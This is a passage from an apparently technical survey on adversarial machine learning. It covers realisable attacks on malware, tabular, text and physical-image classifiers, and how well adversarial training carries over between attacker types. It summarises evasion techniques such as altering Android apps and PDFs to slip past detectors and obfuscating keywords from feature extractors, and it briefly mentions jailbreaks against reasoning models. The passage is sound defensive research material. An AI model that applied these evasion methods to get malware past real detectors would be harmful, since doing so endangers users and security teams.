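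The theorem doesn't determine which alternative holds for a given task. The 2024 paper proves that a defence exists, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, if the correct classifier belongs to a sufficiently simple class (one of bounded VC dimension). Gluch and colleagues use public-key encryption to construct a task with no efficient defence. Each input contains the correct label, a single bit, in both encrypted and unencrypted form. The attacker replaces the unencrypted copy with a random bit. No efficient defender can read the encrypted label or detect a mismatch, so every such defender is wrong about half the time.

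Checking for disagreement works only if each input has a single correct answer. For generative tasks, which may have many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues construct a case just below the quadratic gap that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence with a fixed model. Each question is a stage in a long computation that nobody can speed up, and a valid answer is a sufficiently later stage. Encryption hides which stage a question is at. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until the model reaches a stage it can't get past, then submits that stage as an encrypted question.

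A defender who may compute after receiving the question can carry out the missing steps on the encrypted data. The defence takes about √S operations, on top of about S for training, and withstands attackers of size about S. No fixed model with the same training budget can match this defence. It is still unknown whether every generative task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic gap, and whether a smaller gap is enough for classification.

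### Ordinary images and text

Ordinary photographs have no signature or encrypted label. A camera could sign its files, which would reveal later edits, but it would also sign a photograph of an altered road sign. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational limits can protect image classifiers. They argue that a large input can be changed in so many ways that a big gap between what bounded and unbounded attackers can do is conceivable. Gradient search succeeds against undefended networks, which suggests that they have no such gap, but a failed search does not show that a defended network has one.

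Tasks that have an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn look equally unusual. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any such task would provide the basis for secret-key encryption, where "hard to learn" means that one efficient attacker defeats every efficiently learned classifier. They would be very surprised if natural image classification yielded cryptography, and suggest that researchers may not have found the right training algorithm. Because the definition is so strict, this result does not rule out milder computational obstacles.

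Language models are closer to the setting of Gluch and colleagues because the attacker can write anything and the model can spend extra computation on each prompt. Gluch and colleagues cite experiments by Zaremba and colleagues in which more computation made reasoning models more robust to many attacks, though not when the attacker could divert the reasoning or cut it short. The theorem supports the general idea that computing after the input arrives can help. However, the defence in the proof runs a separate computation that does not use the trained model, so it does not represent a chatbot that thinks for longer.

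## Which perturbations can be made in real objects?

An attacker who finds a point in the ball that causes an error has only a list of numbers. To use it, the attacker needs a program, record, sentence or printed surface that produces those numbers when the system examines it. This is easy with an image file, because the numbers are the pixels and the attacker can save them. With most other things, making the object is harder than finding the point, and more computing power doesn't help if no suitable object exists.

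### From numbers back to objects

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the difficulty by distinguishing problem space, which contains the real objects, from feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier takes as input. The feature mapping φ turns each object z into its features x = φ(z). Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, uses a simple mapping in which each feature is 1 if the app contains a certain component, such as a permission or a web address, and 0 if it doesn't.

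The attacker has to find an object that φ maps to the chosen list of numbers. Some lists come from no object, and others come from many objects, only some of which do what the attacker wants. For software, φ is also typically not differentiable, so a gradient may show which features to change but not how to change the program.

### A record that has to add up

Suppose an insurance claim has three fields: parts (a), labour (b) and their total (t). The claim is (0.40, 0.20, 0.60) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.03. Each field can move independently within this budget, so the allowed points form a cube. A claim is valid only if t = a + b, and the valid claims form a flat slice through the cube. The slice has no volume, so a point drawn at random from the cube is valid with probability zero. If the fields move in steps of 0.01, the cube contains 343 records, of which 37 (about 11%) are valid. With steps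 of 0.001, only about 1.2% are valid.

Let a classifier compute the score 2a + b − 2t and flag any claim that scores below −0.10. The table shows what an attacker can do:

| Claim (a, b, t) | Adds up? | Largest change | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.40, 0.20, 0.60 | Yes | 0 | −0.20 | Yes |
| FGSM: 0.43, 0.23, 0.57 | No | 0.03 | −0.05 | No |
| FGSM with the total corrected: 0.43, 0.23, 0.66 | Yes | 0.06 | −0.23 | Yes |
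| Best valid claim in the ball: 0.40, 0.17, 0.57 | Yes | 0.03 | −0.17 | Yes |
| Labour relabelled as parts: 0.51, 0.09, 0.60 | Yes | 0.11 | −0.09 | No |

An attacker who can change a claim freely can raise the score by 0.15, but one who must keep the total correct can raise it by only 0.03. For valid claims the score reduces to −b, so most of the classifier's apparent weakness is to claims that nobody could submit. If the attacker runs FGSM and then corrects the total, the resulting claim looks more suspicious than the original.

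The last row shows the opposite effect. A fraudster who ignores the ball can move money from labour to parts and still collect the same total. This change is almost four times the budget, so a proof that the classifier withstands every change of up to 0.03 would not cover it.

### What a real change has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four kinds of constraint:

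| Constraint | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker has a way to make the change | Adding code to an app without removing any |
| Preserved meaning | The object still does or means what it did before | A malicious program still passes tests of its original behaviour |
| Plausibility | The object looks genuine to someone who inspects it | Source code still seems to be a person's work |
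| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives any cleaning before classification | Compressing an image doesn't erase the perturbation |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore treat a modified program's meaning as preserved if it passes a set of tests, so the program could still behave differently in ways the tests don't check.

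Meeting these constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. If an attacker adds one function call to an app, the app may also need the call's parameters and the code on which it depends, and the detector may read those as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as η. If T is the sequence of changes to the object and δ is the perturbation the attacker wanted, the classifier receives

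φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Because η does not come from the gradient, it can help or hurt the attacker. In the insurance claim, correcting the total was a side effect that cancelled the whole gain.

Two theorems connect feature space and problem space. Let Ω be the set of feature changes that the domain's rules permit. The first theorem is that a successful attack on the real object can exist only if some change in Ω fools the classifier. The second is that if the attacker can also turn every change in Ω into a valid object, a successful attack in feature space guarantees one in problem space. Digital image editing nearly meets this condition. The first theorem helps a defender only if Ω includes every change that real attackers can make. A small norm ball may leave some of these out, as the relabelled claim shows.

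*Phantomware* (2026) adds that a detector may correctly flag every working variant of a malicious program. In that case no attack algorithm can succeed, even if many adversarial points surround the program in feature space. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but finding out how often it happens is harder.

### Programs that still have to run

Altered Windows malware must keep a valid file format, still run and still do its original harm, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* by Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021). The survey calls finding such a file a significant challenge, even for an attacker who already knows which features to aim for.

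Pierazzi and colleagues nevertheless reported that every malicious Android app they managed to alter evaded detection. They added material from harmless apps to the malicious ones and tested the results on Drebin and on Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin hardened against attack. The 100% success rate excludes apps on which their tools crashed. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

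Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that measuring an attacker's effort with a norm overestimates how robust Sec-SVM is. Sec-SVM spreads its weights over many features, so an attacker has to change more of them. Its designers counted this as robustness, but Pierazzi and colleagues found that the extra changes take the attacker little effort, because one piece of added code can alter many features at once.

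A re-test in 2026 complicates the story. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, ran the original code on 100 malicious apps. Two of its components were incompatible, so it built only four altered apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. The four could be installed, but all of them failed when they ran. The researchers repaired this fault and then a second one, and checked the results with increasingly strict tests. They also tested published apps from another attack, called ADE, and apps from their own new attack:

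| Attack | Passes basic checks | Runs without errors | Same behaviour as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| After the first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| After both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack.) Earlier studies mostly ran only the basic checks, which every attack in the table passes. Once repaired, the older attack evaded both detectors every time, so the main doubt is whether the altered apps still worked as intended.

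The older attack's side effects were also larger than estimated. It changed 20.7 features per app against Drebin, where the estimate was 5.0, and 26.6 against Sec-SVM, where the estimate was 13.3. It altered about 913 components in an average app and made the file 24% larger.

DroidBreaker evaded both detectors on every app, changing an average of only 1.0 feature against Drebin and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. An idealised attack that edited the features directly needed the same average number of changes. Of the four apps that failed the strictest test, two broke when repackaged even without any changes, and the monitoring software could not fully trace the other two. The gap between feature space and problem space therefore depended largely on the attacker's tools. A defender who measured it with the older code would have greatly overestimated the detector's security.

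The strict tests also lower the success rates of attackers who can only query a detector. With 40 queries, an earlier attack called AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin with 84% of apps from one collection. Scano and colleagues estimate that allowing for apps that no longer work properly lowers this rate to 48%, and lowers DroidBreaker's corresponding rate from 94% to 86%.

Some detectors run a program and read the sequence of requests it makes to the operating system. The same program may make different requests each time, so φ has no single output for it, and a perturbation computed for one run may fail on the next. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) counted an attack as successful only if the altered program evaded the detector when it ran again. Their best success rate was still 99%, and 89% of the altered programs kept their original behaviour. They tested two detectors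 in a controlled environment and call the evaluation preliminary.

Realistic attacks are usually slower. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured the average time needed to produce one example:

| Domain | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.15 seconds | 0.57 and 0.7 seconds |
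| Botnet traffic | 0.12 seconds | 0.95 seconds |
| Windows malware | 0.002 seconds | 36 and 45.3 seconds |

The slowest realistic attack took 45 seconds per program, 22,650 times as long as PGD. That is a serious problem for a defender who needs many thousands of examples, but an attacker who has only one program to disguise can easily wait that long.

### Records with rules between the fields

Records in tables are easier to study than programs because researchers can often write the rules down as formulas. A loan application, for instance, contains the amount L, the interest rate per period R, the number of payments T and the instalment I, which must satisfy

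I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. An attacker who raises the amount to 10,100 must also raise the instalment to 335.46, regardless of the gradient.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, used this formula among others. Their loan data had 10 rules relating fields to each other and 19 fields that the attacker could not change. Their botnet data had 360 such rules and 324 fixed fields. They attacked neural networks and counted how many inputs led to an error, first ignoring the rules and then enforcing them:

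| Attack | Loans, ignoring rules | Loans, obeying rules | Botnet, ignoring rules | Botnet, obeying rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then repair by a solver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD with a penalty for broken rules | 22.0% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Genetic search | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

None of PGD's examples obeyed the rules. Repairing them afterwards also failed, because the solver either found no valid record nearby or found one that the network classified correctly. The genetic search evolves a population of records and treats obeying the rules as one of its goals. The researchers started it from copies of the original record, because that record already obeyed the rules, and the search fooled both networks almost every time. PGD's failure was therefore due to its own limits and is almost no evidence that the networks are safe.

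The attackers in these experiments knew all the rules and the classifier's output scores, which real loan applicants would not know. The type of classifier also affected the success rate. Against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the same genetic search succeeded on 41.5% of loan applications but only 5.4% of botnet records.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar result for a network intrusion detector. An attack designed for images changed the detector's answer on 81.8% of 1,000 records, but many of the altered records were invalid. For example, a field that marks the state of a connection must be 0 or 1, but it reached 247,739 in some records. When the researchers forced the altered records back into a valid format, the attack's success rate fell to 42.9%.

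Silva and colleagues also propose a score that discounts an attack's success rate according to how far the attack moves a typical record, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%. The score shrinks the whole success rate by a common factor, so the 0.12% is not the share of records that were valid. Their format checks leave out most relationships between fields, so the 42.9% may still include some impossible connections.

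The discount can mislead a defender who tests only with unsuitable attacks. On a scale where 100 is the most robust, the detector's worst-case score was 73 against the image attacks and 13 against attacks adapted to tables. The most successful adapted attack, A2PM, changed the detector's answer on 89.2% of records and needed no discount.

Researchers check some constraints far more often than others. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies, all of which measured how often the attack succeeded. Forty-four considered whether the altered records were feasible, 28 enforced relationships between fields, 11 considered plausibility and 6 considered whether the records kept their original meaning. The review cites Kireev and colleagues, who object to this last criterion. They argue that an attack on tabular data, such as the relabelled insurance claim,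 is a real threat whenever a feasible record achieves the attacker's goal, whether or not it keeps the original meaning.

### Can a generator learn to obey the rules?

Generators trained only on examples often break even simple rules. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) tested five generators of artificial records. On one dataset, more than 95% of each generator's samples broke at least one rule. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) reports violation rates between 8.5% and 100% for two generators on five datasets.

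Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, prove that if a generator's outputs have a density, they satisfy an exact equation with probability zero. In the insurance example, this is because the valid claims have zero volume in the space of possible outputs. Training with a penalty can't change this. The remedy is to have the network generate only a and b, then compute the total from them.

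For inequalities, Stoian and colleagues add a layer that goes through the fields in order and changes each one by the smallest amount needed to satisfy the rules. Suppose the first field must be at least as large as the second, and the second must exceed 5. If the network outputs (7, 3), the layer changes this to (7, 5.1), where 0.1 is a chosen safety margin. They prove that the output always satisfies any set of linear inequalities that don't contradict each other. *Beyond the convexity assumption* extends the guarantee to rules whose valid records form a non-convex region. *Constrained Tabular Diffusion for Finance* (2026) describes a method that enforces constraints at every step of a diffusion model's generation without retraining the model.

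A valid record may still be implausible. In a record of a taxi trip, the drop-off must come after the pick-up. If a network often gets the order wrong, the repair layer places the drop-off just after the pick-up, so many of the generated trips last almost no time. Upreti and Belle found that this can happen even when every standard measure of quality looks fine. They instead generate the pick-up time and a positive duration, then add the two to get the drop-off time. On four datasets, this brought the distribution of differences between such ordered values up to 25 times closer to the real one on a standard measure.

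These methods generate realistic data but are not attacks by themselves. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) turned four such generators into attacks and added the repair layer. Applying the layer to the finished generators' outputs raised the success rate in 38 of 48 comparisons, with the largest increase from 31% to 93%. Only valid records counted as successes, so part of the benefit came from repairing attacks that had broken a rule.

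A direct genetic search still outperformed the repaired generators overall, with the highest success rate in 9 of 12 tests. On one dataset, no generator caused more errors than the classifier made on unaltered records. A network can therefore learn to produce valid attacks, at least where the rules are linear, but it may not find the most damaging valid record.

### Text that people have to read

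Anyone can type any sequence of characters, so text has no equivalent of a program that won't start. However, a language classifier converts words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a small change to the embedding of "good" usually produces one that corresponds to no word. Attackers therefore swap whole words or characters. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, one such attack tried to preserve meaning by using look-alike characters and synonyms. Its designers also surveyed readers to check that the results were plausible.

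Words with similar embeddings can differ in meaning, and even a true synonym may not fit the sentence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading attacks that substitute synonyms. The changes often failed to preserve the meaning, and 38% of them introduced grammatical errors. The researchers then used surveys of readers to set stricter limits on substitutions. These limits better preserved meaning and grammar, but they reduced the attacks' success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

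*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a survey of 378 people about altered texts and concludes that the existing attacks were impractical wherever a person reads the text. The objection is weaker for attacks on a spam filter or an automatic moderator, which may act before anyone reads the message. It hardly applies to jailbreaks, because the attacker doesn't need to keep the meaning of an earlier prompt.

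### Colours, angles and cameras

A physical attacker controls an object but not the picture a camera takes of it. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a fine pattern may not be visible from a distance. Sunlight, shadow, motion and the camera's processing also change the pixels. The attacker also can't alter the background, whereas an attacker who edits the image file can change every pixel.

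Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) dealt with this uncertainty in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by optimising the average result over many possible views. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered object x′ that solves

max over x′ of E [ log P(target label | t(x′)) ], subject to E [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] ≤ ε

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in distance or lighting. At each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient for each and follows the average gradient. The budget applies to the average difference between the transformed original and adversarial images, so it limits the change a camera would record rather than the change to the object.

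Averaging over viewpoints can change which pattern an attacker chooses. Suppose a classifier recognises an object with a margin of 1.5 from the front, the left and the right. Pattern A lowers the margin by 5 from the front but raises it by 1 from each side. Pattern B lowers it by 2 from every direction. An attacker who considers only the front view would choose A, which fails from both sides. The average reductions are 1 for A and 2 for B, so an attacker who averages would choose B, which works from all three directions.

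Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, a turtle twice, and something else 16 times. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso was less successful, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled baseball.

The attack succeeds only under the conditions the attacker anticipated. If the real camera adds a kind of blur that the simulation left out, the average over simulated conditions no longer predicts the result. Digregorio and colleagues faced a similar problem with programs that behave differently from run to run, and one of their strategies also uses several recorded runs at once.

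### Spectacles and stop signs

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, an early demonstration with people, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterns on spectacle frames to fool a face-recognition network. Their objective penalised colours that the printer could not reproduce and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They optimised the pattern over several photographs of the wearer so that it would still work when the wearer moved slightly. The network identified one male researcher wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the images tested.

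The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, and the colours there could change drastically. An observer would notice the spectacles but might think they were just garish, which Pierazzi and colleagues describe as plausible deniability. They also note that the attack was not robust to particular lighting or camera distances.

Road signs are a harder test because the camera moves. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. The attack succeeded in 100% of the images taken in laboratory conditions and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. But the target was a research classifier whose parameters the attackers knew, and success was counted separately for each frame.

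Commercial cars gave less consistent results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues tested several academic attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested.

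One likely reason, according to the researchers, is that many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it until the car has passed its location. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent every detection along the approach. If an attack hides a sign in 85% of frames and the frames are independent, it hides the sign in all of 20 frames only about 4% of the time. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true figure could be much higher, but a success rate per frame doesn't measure the danger to a driver.

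Memory helps the attacker, however, when the goal is to make the car detect a sign that isn't there. If a false sign fools the system in only 15% of frames, the chance of at least one detection in 20 independent frames is about 96%. A norm ball around a single image represents neither this attack nor the one that memory protects against.

The tests show that success against a classifier in a laboratory is weak evidence about a whole vehicle. They don't show that commercial systems are safe, since at least one function failed completely, and an attacker who knew about the memory could plan for it. Kamal and colleagues, who scanned printed ballots in 2026, also found that the best digital attack need not be the best one on paper.

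### Measuring effort instead of distance

A physical change that takes little effort can be large in feature space. If a sticker on a sign covers 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, about 2%, and changes each colour value there by 0.5, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 27. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 size of at most about 12, even if the attacker uses the full budget on every pixel. Yet that budget also allows many changes that no sticker could produce, such as faint changes to the sky behind the sign.

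Some researchers have replaced distance with a measure closer to the attacker's interests. The review of tabular attacks describes a method by Kireev and colleagues that builds a graph of feasible records. Each edge is a change that the attacker can make, weighted by its real-world cost. The attack searches for the cheapest path to a record that the classifier gets wrong. Another study in the review measured success by how much money the bank lost.

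These measures require facts that a norm does not, such as the price of a false invoice or the chance that an inspector will look. In the insurance example, one false invoice might move either 0.01 or 0.11 from labour to parts. The two changes would then cost the fraudster the same, although only the smaller one lies in the ball.

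## Does training against one kind of attacker protect against another?

A defender usually trains a classifier against one kind of attack and then faces others. A guarantee for one set of changes, such as a norm ball, covers only attackers who stay within that set.

A detector that reads two yes/no features shows what can go wrong when the defender trains against the wrong set of perturbations. Suppose half of all files are malicious. Every malicious file contains a script, which it needs to do harm, and no harmless file contains one. 90% of harmless files name an author, but only 10% of malicious files do. A detector that flags every file with a script makes no mistakes, and an attacker who can add an author but can't remove the script can't evade it.

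If the designer now imagines an attacker who can change either feature, but only one per file, that attacker evades the detector every time by removing the script. The designer's best response is to flag every file that has a script or lacks an author. The imagined attacker then succeeds only with the 10% of malicious files that name an author, but the detector also flags 10% of harmless files. These false alarms bring no extra protection against the real attacker.

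The new detector still fails against an attacker who can make two changes: disguise the script so that the detector misses it, and add an author.

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the examples that a particular attack has found, but the classifier may still misclassify other examples that the attacker could produce. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how far protection carries over to other kinds of attacker.

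### Impossible examples as training data

Realistic attacks are slow, so a defender would prefer to train on examples that are quick to generate, even if nobody could produce them in reality. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether this protects against realistic attacks.

For text, their cheap attack swapped characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", and their realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. For botnet traffic and Windows malware, the cheap attack was PGD, which ignores the rules that real records and programs obey. The realistic attacks were FENCE, which adjusts related traffic fields together, and AIMED, which edits a program and runs it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to check that it still works. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under the realistic attack:

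| Task | No hardening | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

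Training on adversarial examples that take little compute to generate gave full protection for botnet traffic, some for text and almost none for malware. Training on text for 20 rounds instead of 5, or on 6,000 malware examples instead of 1,500, did not narrow the gap in protection.

Whether an example obeyed the rules did not determine how useful it was for training. None of the PGD examples for botnet traffic were valid records, yet training on them protected the detector completely. It also reduced ordinary performance less than training on the realistic FENCE examples did. On the Virut data, a standard score on unaltered traffic fell from 80.0 to 78.8 with PGD and to 71.9 with FENCE. For malware, the researchers also trained on examples from a genetic search, all of which obeyed the known rules between features. Accuracy under the AIMED attack was then 75.8%, slightly lower than with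 no hardening.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the attacks move an input. They measured whether two attacks push it in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same and 0 means at right angles. They also divided the distance each attack moves an input by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker is aiming for:

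| Task | Similarity of direction | Relative distance, cheap attack | Relative distance, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE both relied most heavily on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, AIMED moved programs about 2,000 times as far as PGD did, so the PGD training examples covered only a tiny region around each program. The text attacks moved examples in similar directions and over similar distances, but character swaps produced examples clustered in a few places, while synonym substitutions produced more widely spread ones. This difference in spread may be why the protection was only partial.

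Three tasks are a small basis for a general rule, and the training methods differed. The botnet detector was a neural network trained on newly generated attacks throughout training. The malware detector was a random forest retrained on a stored batch of examples, and the PGD examples in that batch came from a separate neural network. PGD may therefore have failed on malware partly because its examples transferred poorly between models. However, the genetic search did no better, even though it needs no gradients and therefore no separate network to supply them.

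### Features the attacker has to keep

Malicious PDF files are a real version of the example with the script. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied four detectors of such files. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, classify a file by which objects it contains and how they are linked. The other two, both versions of PDFRate, use the file's content and metadata, such as counts of certain keywords.

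The researchers' main realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects, keeps the most promising variants and checks in a sandbox that they still do harm. They retrained each detector either on EvadeML's files or on feature lists altered by an idealised attacker, who could change any feature but paid a penalty that grew with the total change. Then they ran EvadeML on 100 new malicious files. The table shows how many files failed to evade each detector:

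| Detector | Original | Trained on EvadeML | Trained on any feature changes | Same, with some features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 96 | 100 | Not tested |
| PDFRate, yes/no features | 100 | Not needed | 100 | 100 |

The idealised attacker was a good substitute for EvadeML with PDFRate but a poor one with SL2013 and Hidost. Tong and colleagues improved it, as the last column shows, by barring it from changing what they call conserved features. They left the rest of the method as it was. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would stop the file from doing harm. Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features qualify, including one for a script that runs when the file opens.

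This made the modelled attacker weaker, yet training against it made the detectors safer. A likely reason is that if the threat model lets the attacker delete the script, the attacker has little need for the less obvious changes a real one could make, so few of those changes appear in the training data.

Training against too powerful an attacker also reduced accuracy on ordinary files. After training against an attacker who could change any feature, Hidost caught noticeably fewer malicious files at false alarm rates below 1%, which a detector needs if it scans mostly harmless files. Reducing the penalty on changes, which strengthens the imagined attacker, made SL2013 slightly more robust but further reduced its performance on ordinary files. Holding the conserved features constant recovered much of this loss for SL2013 and for the yes/no version of PDFRate.

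The conserved features are not enough by themselves. A version of SL2013 that used only those eight withstood EvadeML every time, but it still missed 11% of ordinary malicious files while raising false alarms on 4% of harmless ones. Experts also can't always guess which features matter. When the researchers held only the JavaScript-related features fixed, SL2013 withstood EvadeML on all 100 files, but Hidost did so on only 53.

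### Attacks that training left out

Judged by EvadeML alone, training on EvadeML looks like a reliable defence. Tong and colleagues then tried attacks that none of the detectors had met. MalGAN, which uses a generator to add features from harmless files to malicious ones, evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time. It never evaded the detectors trained against the idealised attacker with conserved features fixed. (The researchers did not build MalGAN's outputs as actual PDF files, but adding objects to a PDF is easy.)

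Another attack wrote names such as "JavaScript" in a numerical code that PDF software understands but PDFRate's feature extractor does not. This changed the conserved features that the extractor recorded, so a detector that used only those features caught none of the files. The EvadeML-trained version of PDFRate with numerical features caught about 30%. The version with yes/no features, which was trained with the conserved features held fixed, caught 98%, even though the attack changed those features. A detector can therefore stop an attack it was not trained against, but this is not guaranteed.

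These results suggest that, at least for PDF files, training against an idealised attacker protects better than training against any single real attack. A real attack explores only the changes its designers thought of, and a detector can learn to recognise that attack's patterns. Training on a real attack looked more promising in the text experiments of Dyrmishi and colleagues. Training on TextFooler raised accuracy on offensive tweets from 18.5% to 45.0% under PWWS, an attack not used in training. But PWWS also replaces words with synonyms, so it resembles TextFooler much more than MalGAN resembles EvadeML.

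Another option is to train on every kind of change a real attacker could make, and on nothing else. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, did this for a model used in a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox. The researchers listed the changes an attacker could make to a compiled program and that would show up in the report. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to find sequences of these changes that evade the model. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attacks' success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

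Each step of this method makes a feasible change to a valid program, so the method never has to convert a list of features back into a program. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that training on impossible changes can reduce robustness to real ones. Their approach depends on having a complete list of feasible changes. The list omits rewriting the program's source code, for example, so the result does not cover attackers who do that.

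### Spectacles, stickers and rectangles

Physical attacks on images usually make large changes to a small area, whereas the ℓ∞ ball allows small changes everywhere. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether training against perturbations in a norm ball protects against the patterned spectacles and stop-sign stickers used in earlier studies. They added the patterns to digital images instead of printing them, which makes the attacker somewhat stronger than a real one.

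For face recognition, the best defence was training with PGD at a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255. Accuracy under strong spectacle attacks stayed below 40%. Accuracy on unaltered faces fell below 70%, about 20 points lower than without the defence. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and outputs the most common answer, did worse against spectacles, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks. Against stickers, however, it kept slightly more than 60% accuracy, while the best network trained with PGD kept less than 50%.

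Training with a larger budget did not solve the problem. Networks trained on road signs with a budget of 32 steps per pixel misclassified more than 90% of unaltered images. Even that budget would not cover a black sticker on a white background, which changes pixels by 255 steps. A budget large enough to cover the sticker would cover every possible image.

Wu and colleagues found that the same networks were much more robust to the norm-bounded attacks used in training, so the training had worked, but against the wrong attacker. They proposed a different attacker, who places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern. This resembles an ℓ0 budget, except that the altered pixels must be next to each other.

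This attacker is also an abstraction, since real spectacles and stickers are not rectangles. Wu and colleagues nevertheless report that training against it protected much better against the physical attacks than either PGD training or randomised smoothing. It worked better because the rectangles, like real spectacles and stickers, make large changes confined to a small area.

### Training against a generator

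Defenders can also choose an attacker that is too weak. Hamm and Mehra describe the choice as a trade-off, because a large class of attacks makes training difficult while a small one leaves out the attacks that matter. They trained classifiers against a small attack network and then attacked them with FGSM. They also did the reverse. The table gives error rates for budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1:

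| Classifier trained against | MNIST, attack network | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, attack network | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 98.3% | 50.4% | 76.6% |
| Attack network | 1.8% | 11.6% | 23.9% | 73.1% |
| FGSM | 100% | 14.4% | 34.3% | 48.1% |

On CIFAR-10, training against the attack network nearly cancelled that network's effect, given that an undefended classifier already gets 22.2% of unaltered images wrong. But it gave almost no protection against FGSM. On MNIST, training against the attack network also protected well against FGSM, but training against FGSM didn't protect against the attack network. Both attackers had the same perturbation budget, so the size of the budget can't explain these failures. Each classifier had learned to resist the perturbations within that budget that its training attacker could produce.

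Training a classifier on examples from one attack method may not protect it even against new examples from the same method. Hamm and Mehra retrained an MNIST classifier on FGSM examples until it misclassified only 1.5% of such examples. When they generated new FGSM examples against the retrained classifier, it misclassified 89.2% of them.

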